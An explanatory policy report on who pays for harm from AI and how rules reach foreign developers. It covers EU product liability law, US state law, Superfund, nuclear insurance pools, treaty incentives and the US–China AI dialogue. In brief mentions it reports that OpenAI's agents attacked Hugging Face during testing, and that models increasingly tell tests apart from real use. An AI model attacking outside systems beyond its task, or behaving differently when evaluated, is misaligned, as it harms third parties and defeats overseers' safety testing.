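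Germany has gone further on evidence. At a hearing in April, the German consumer federation criticised the government's bill for not requiring third parties to disclose evidence, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national parliament had the power to require this. Parliament added the requirement anyway, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so a German court could order C to produce its records in a case against A. C could still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption that A's model was defective.

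### National laws and the deadline

Each EU country had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into its own law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), written about two months before the deadline, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

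If France is late putting the directive into national law, E's patient might have to argue that a French law based on the 1985 rules already covers an AI model. Courts generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it, although they must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

The national laws are also supposed to be nearly identical, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found notable differences among the drafts available in June. According to Eversheds Sutherland, for example, Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for when technical difficulties help the claimant. The United Kingdom's Law Commission has proposed strict liability for software and AI but does not expect to report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

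### The same loss in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only claims about the app's design. Since January 2026, California has barred firms that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

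States also divide losses differently. Florida uses several liability in most negligence cases, so the patient in the example would recover €7 million there. Texas generally makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility is above 50%, so A would owe €5 million at 50% but €10 million at 51%. In an ordinary negligence case in California, liability is joint and several for financial losses but only several for pain and suffering. If the financial losses were €7 million and pain and suffering €3 million, the patient could recover all of the financial losses and 70% of the rest, or €9.1 million.

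Two bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when doctors and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about their models. Under that bill, A might owe the patient nothing. Both bills will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some lawsuits would also leave victims or other firms to bear more of the loss.

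### Superfund and the cost of dividing the bill

The United States has more than forty years of experience with joint liability among large groups of firms. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the present owner of a polluted site can be liable for cleaning it up, as can some past owners and the firms that produced or transported the waste. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Liability is usually joint and several unless a firm can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Firms can also be liable for waste they dumped before the law existed.

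This makes it easier for the government to find someone who can pay, but that firm then has a strong reason to sue the others. In a case over a landfill in Pennsylvania, the first defendants brought in more than a hundred other parties, who brought in hundreds more. Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation found in *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992) that the insurers they studied had spent 88% of their outlays on lawyers and other transaction costs, much of it in disputes with their own customers over what the policies covered. For a few very large industrial firms, the share was 21%. These figures come from the 1980s, before most of the expensive clean-up work had begun, so they probably overstate the share spent on transaction costs over a site's whole history.

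An AI accident would usually involve fewer firms than a landfill, but their contributions could be harder to separate. The Directive spares the patient this second round of litigation by making A pay first, but it doesn't make the litigation cheaper. A and D could reduce the cost by agreeing in advance how to divide a loss whose source nobody can trace.

Superfund also shows the risk of making B liable just because it owns the chips. In 1990, a federal appeals court suggested that a lender might have to pay for a clean-up if it could influence how a borrower handled waste. Banks became wary of lending to businesses that handled waste, and in 1996 Congress protected lenders who take no part in management. A similar rule for AI would protect a financing company that only collects lease payments, but not one that takes over a cluster and runs it.

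### Price-Anderson and a fund for AI

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents too large for one nuclear company to cover. Owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each large American reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if necessary. With 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions come to about $16.3 billion. The companies' liability ends there, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses. In 2024, Congress extended the system to 2065.

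If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, the second layer, at $100 million per reactor. Owners can be charged at most about $25 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the money would take about four years. The owner of the damaged reactor would contribute no more to this layer than anyone else, which gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Shipowners' mutual clubs give their members a similar reason to care about each other's conduct.

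No accident has ever required the second layer. After Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But $16.3 billion would cover less than a tenth of the cost of a disaster like Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 at about ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $190 billion at the time. Critics therefore see the cap on liability as a subsidy. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, though any such figure depends on guesses about very rare accidents.

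Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against them. A larger loss could be shared by charging developers in proportion to their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers it covers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips in December 2025, so a $10 billion loss would cost them about $1,640 per chip. OpenAI would pay about $2.8 billion.

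Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and membership in the fund would be harder to enforce than it is for nuclear reactors. Nuclear plants need a licence, so the government can make insurance a condition of operating a plant. Most AI developers need no licence, so a newcomer could stay out of the fund until it had caused an accident.

### What insurers cover now

Insurance for AI is still limited. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. Insurers don't have to use these clauses, and many older policies don't mention AI, so a hospital may not know whether it has cover until it makes a claim.

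Other insurers sell policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by a system performing worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy might pay the resulting claims. Such policies suit ordinary errors, which insurers can measure before they set a price. Rare disasters are much harder to insure, especially when a fault in one popular model could injure customers of thousands of policyholders on the same day.

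Without insurance, a firm with few assets has little to lose from a large claim. Suppose D is worth €20 million and could spend €1 million a year to remove a 1% annual chance of causing €1 billion of harm. The precaution would prevent €10 million of expected harm a year, but because D can lose no more than its €20 million, the precaution is worth only €200,000 a year to D. If the law required D to carry €500 million of insurance, the precaution would reduce expected claims on the policy by €5 million a year. D would then have good reason to pay for it, as long as the insurer could check that the precaution was in place and lowered the premium accordingly.

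Compulsory insurance could also put small firms out of business if premiums are high or no insurer will cover them. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers could discourage the use of AI agents unless firms have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. A public compensation scheme could cover victims in the meantime. The Directive lets member states set one up for people who can't collect because the liable firms are insolvent, preferably without using public money. The German consumer federation suggested modelling such a scheme on Germany's travel guarantee fund, which protects customers when a tour operator fails.

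### Harm that money cannot repair

No fund could compensate for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and the firm responsible might not survive to be sued. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should therefore award punitive damages for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. If releasing a certain kind of model carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million per release. If one release in a hundred leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit, each lawsuit would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages for developers to pay for the full expected harm.

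That would be difficult in practice. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a patient who had lost $10 million could expect well under $100 million in punitive damages. Courts would also have to quantify a disaster that has never happened.

Another 2024 paper, Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government collect the money in advance. Every frontier developer would pay a fee based on the risk its models pose. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that risk in a survey designed to reward honest answers. Some of the fees would fund safety research, so the scheme could do some good even if compensation later proved impossible. But experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is, and if one puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the fair fee differs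 by a factor of 100. A government that couldn't settle on a credible fee could instead require safety measures directly or block the release.

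## How can duties reach holders in other countries or outside the arrangement?

If developer A, an American company, breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. With a turnover of €20 billion, A could owe €600 million. But American courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments, so the Commission can count on the money only if A has property in Europe or wants to keep doing business there.

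Most authorities influence foreign firms mainly by controlling access to their market. Ports do this when they detain unsafe ships. Similarly, the Commission can demand access to A's model for evaluation and order A to restrict or withdraw the model, because A wants European customers.

The law also gives the Commission a contact inside the EU. A's representative there must keep A's technical documentation for ten years and hand it over on request. If the representative has reason to think A is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The fines still fall on A, since the representative may be a small firm with few assets to seize. The new product liability directive goes further by letting injured people claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

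The strength of these powers depends on how much the European market is worth to A. If A makes €150 million a year in profit from European customers, it will probably accept rules that cost it €40 million a year, but not rules that cost €200 million, because it could withdraw the product instead. Hospital group E would then lose the service, and A would still owe any fine for earlier breaches, but the Commission would have little influence over what A did next.

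A could also follow European rules only in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU standards that occurs when a company finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world. The London think tank Chatham House finds that this has not yet happened with AI. One likely reason is that a developer can offer different versions of a service in different countries at little cost.

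Published weights make withdrawal less effective. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 gave companies based in the EU no right to use the versions that handle images, but those companies could still obtain the weights. If A clearly excluded Europe and downstream modifier D built a product on the weights anyway, the Commission's guidelines would treat D as the model's provider. The law could then reach D, but D couldn't document training it never saw. If A had not excluded Europe, A would remain the provider, and the Commission could fine A but could not make it take back D's copy.

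An authority can also put pressure on a foreign firm through the firms it regulates, as the American remote-access rule does with chip suppliers. A European regulator could stop D from selling its hospital system without A's test results. D would have to get them from A or find another supplier. This works best when D can choose among several models.

### Accepting another country's tests

If every country sets its own conditions, A may have to repeat the same tests many times. Governments can avoid this through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's inspections or certificates. Since 2019, for example, the United States has relied on every EU country's inspections of medicine factories, and the EU relies on American inspections in return. The AI Act would let a foreign body certify high-risk systems for the EU market if its country had an agreement with the EU.

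Recognition could also help keep model weights secret. Suppose six governments each require A to send a copy of its model to their own laboratory, and each laboratory has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. If all six governments relied on one laboratory, the chance would be 1%, but a mistake by that laboratory would mislead all of them. They might therefore prefer two laboratories with different methods.

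Governments can more easily accept another country's test results than its judgment about whether a risk is acceptable. For example, European officials might trust an American laboratory's finding that a model helps untrained people complete 30% of the steps in a dangerous experiment, but consider that figure too high. Even accepting foreign results requires comparable tests, which is why the World Internet Conference report puts coordinated safety evaluation first among its recommendations. Tests are also becoming less reliable. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

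### When the rules conflict

Suppose A's next model is large enough to fall under the American state laws, and a serious incident occurs. A would have to report to New York, California and the EU, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. A can handle the extra paperwork, but the people who write the three reports may be the same people trying to contain the failure. A common form would help, even if each authority kept its own deadline.

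Secrecy laws are harder to reconcile. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets investigators demand data that an American company holds abroad, while EU privacy law restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders. An American cloud company that held E's patient records in France might have to break one law to obey the other. Investigators could avoid part of the problem by asking for technical records without patients' names.

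Developers may also choose a lenient country for their riskiest work. Rules tied to sales don't necessarily stop this, because a developer can train and test a model in one country and sell access to it in another. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so conditions that applied only when a model went on sale would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### Washington against the states

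American states can regulate firms beyond their borders much as the EU does. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere. California's SB 53 also applies to frontier developers in other states.

President Trump wants to limit such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill also failed. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for federal grants they could withhold from states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

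Supporters of a single national rule point out that a model is the same in every state. A firm like D may not be able to afford lawyers who can follow fifty sets of rules, and one state's weak security rules could expose weights that every other state wants to protect. A national regulator could also hire experts that most states would struggle to attract.

The case for letting states experiment is that nobody yet knows which rules work. A bad rule in one state does less damage than a bad national rule, and other states can copy a good one. Experiments don't always lead to fifty different rules. Before New York's RAISE Act took effect, the state changed it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and is still untested, so copying it does little to show which rules work.

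Congress could combine the two by setting a national minimum and letting states go further. American law on car exhaust has worked similarly. California could set stricter limits with federal permission, and other states could choose either standard, so carmakers faced at most two. But Congress withdrew permission for several of California's rules in 2025, so states may not keep their freedom under such an arrangement.

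A federal law that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would be uniform but would also remove SB 53's reporting duty. Depending on how broadly Congress worded it, the law might not end California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the state relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

No government can override other countries the way Congress can override a state. The economist Scott Barrett has argued since the 1990s that treaties must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that their terms make each member better off staying than leaving. In a 1994 paper, he found that such treaties tend to attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

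Suppose ten identical countries are deciding whether to sign a treaty that imposes strict safety rules on their AI developers. The rules cost each country that adopts them 11 and bring a benefit of 4 to each of the ten, including itself. A country that adopts them alone loses 7. Three countries that adopt them together receive 12 each, for a net gain of 1. If one of them left, the other two would each lose 3 and drop the rules, so all three have a reason to stay. But the seven outsiders each receive 12 without adopting the rules, and one that joined would gain only 5. The treaty therefore stops at three members, and the ten countries gain 87 in total, compared with 290 if they all joined.

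Now suppose that members refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and that an outsider loses 2 for each member that refuses.

| Other countries already in | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out, no chip ban | Gain from staying out, with chip ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| 9 | 29 | 36 | 18 |

Without the ban, a country always does better by staying out if its choice doesn't change what the others do. With the ban, it does better by joining once four others have joined. Reaching that point is difficult because the first country to join would lose 7. A minimum-participation clause solves this by keeping the treaty from taking effect until a set number of countries have ratified it. If the number is five, a country can sign early without risk. Once the treaty is in force, members do better by staying in and outsiders do better by joining.

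Requiring all ten countries to ratify would let any one of them hold out for better terms. The others could threaten to abandon the treaty, but there would be little reason to believe them, since the nine could go ahead without the holdout and gain 25 each.

The example assumes that the chip ban costs members nothing, but their chip companies would lose sales and lobby for exceptions. Barrett emphasises that a trade measure works only if members would actually carry it out.

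### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is Barrett's best-known example of success. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals. Members then stopped buying the chemicals from non-members, and later stopped selling to them. A non-member could avoid these trade bans by showing that it obeyed the limits.

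Trade bans alone would have been hard on poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem. The treaty gave them ten more years to comply. In 1990, members also agreed that rich countries would pay into a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion to the fund, and every country in the world now belongs to the treaty. A United Nations assessment in 2022 found that the world had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances.

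It is hard to say how much of this the trade bans achieved, because they came at about the same time as the fund and better substitutes. Conditions were also unusually favourable to agreement, as the American government had estimated that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone.

Compliance was also easy to check from outside. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Inspectors could not use this method to detect a secret copy of a model or learn what a data centre is computing.

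### Peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, operates without a treaty. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Officials from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work. The Task Force puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and puts the worst on a "black list". It can't fine anybody, but banks apply much of the pressure by checking payments to listed countries more closely or refusing them.

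The lists do change laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing sooner than others. But the effect on crime is much less clear. Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the worldwide rules against money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal money.

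They can also be expensive for poorer countries. In a study of 89 emerging and developing economies for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. Some of the decline may have other causes, since countries with weak controls often have other problems. Powerful countries seem less likely to be listed. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but the Task Force has never put it on the grey list. In 2024, the Task Force changed its criteria to put less pressure on the poorest countries.

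AI testing institutes could review one another's countries in the same way, and compute operators might then check customers in listed countries more closely, as banks do. However, most of the countries in the World Internet Conference report lacked stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so they might be listed from the start. Universities in a country with no frontier developer could lose access to computing because the country lacked an incident office it hardly needed. Limiting the reviews to countries with frontier developers or very large data centres would avoid much of this harm.

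### What exists for AI

An international network of AI testing institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members compare methods and have tested some models together. The network can't order a company to hand over a model, and its members depend largely on published weights or developers' consent. Bengio and colleagues note that most AI risk management is still voluntary.

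The United States and China have started a separate dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they held the first session in September under their existing trade consultations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. After a summit later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly the same, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

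Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The two sides scheduled their next session for 27 November.

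Governments can share through the channel only what they know. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had worked out what had happened and reported it. California's law sends incident reports to a state office, while the Treasury leads the talks with China. A useful channel would therefore need a domestic rule that gets reports quickly to the officials who use it.

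Bessent said in an interview that Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

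An earlier channel, which the two countries opened in Geneva in 2024, did not survive the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the delegations were badly matched, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The trade consultations may help the new dialogue last because they bring senior officials together regularly, but they also expose it to trade disputes. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against the new American chip limits, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

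*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much stronger arrangement, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check whether countries regulate frontier AI properly and could eventually audit data centres. Under a linked agreement, countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips.

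| Body | Can it inspect? | Can it share warnings? | Can it impose a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | No, though members can test models they have access to | Yes, but members have no general duty to | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | Yes, once the channel has staff and rules | No |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement (proposed) | Yes | It could pass on what its inspectors find | Yes, by denying a country chips |

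Chatham House thinks binding agreements of this kind are politically impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to secret weights and training processes. Chatham House expects lasting rules, if they come at all, to follow a crisis that makes inaction worse than cooperation. China's objection about secrecy may be easier to meet than the American one. Belfield describes a technique in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work the chip is doing.

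The main incentive for countries to join Belfield's proposed arrangement is access to chips. Many of the steps in making chips can each be carried out by only one to three companies, whereas the restricted goods in the nuclear trade have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Access to chips would be a strong reason for most countries to join, but it may be a weaker one for China, which is building its own chip industry. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy, although he thought China's own chips were probably many years behind.

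The Montreal Protocol's trade ban ended for any country that joined and complied. But American chip controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, so China would not escape them by adopting strict safety rules. To use chip access as an incentive to join a safety agreement, Washington would have to offer to relax some of those controls, even though it introduced them to keep China behind.
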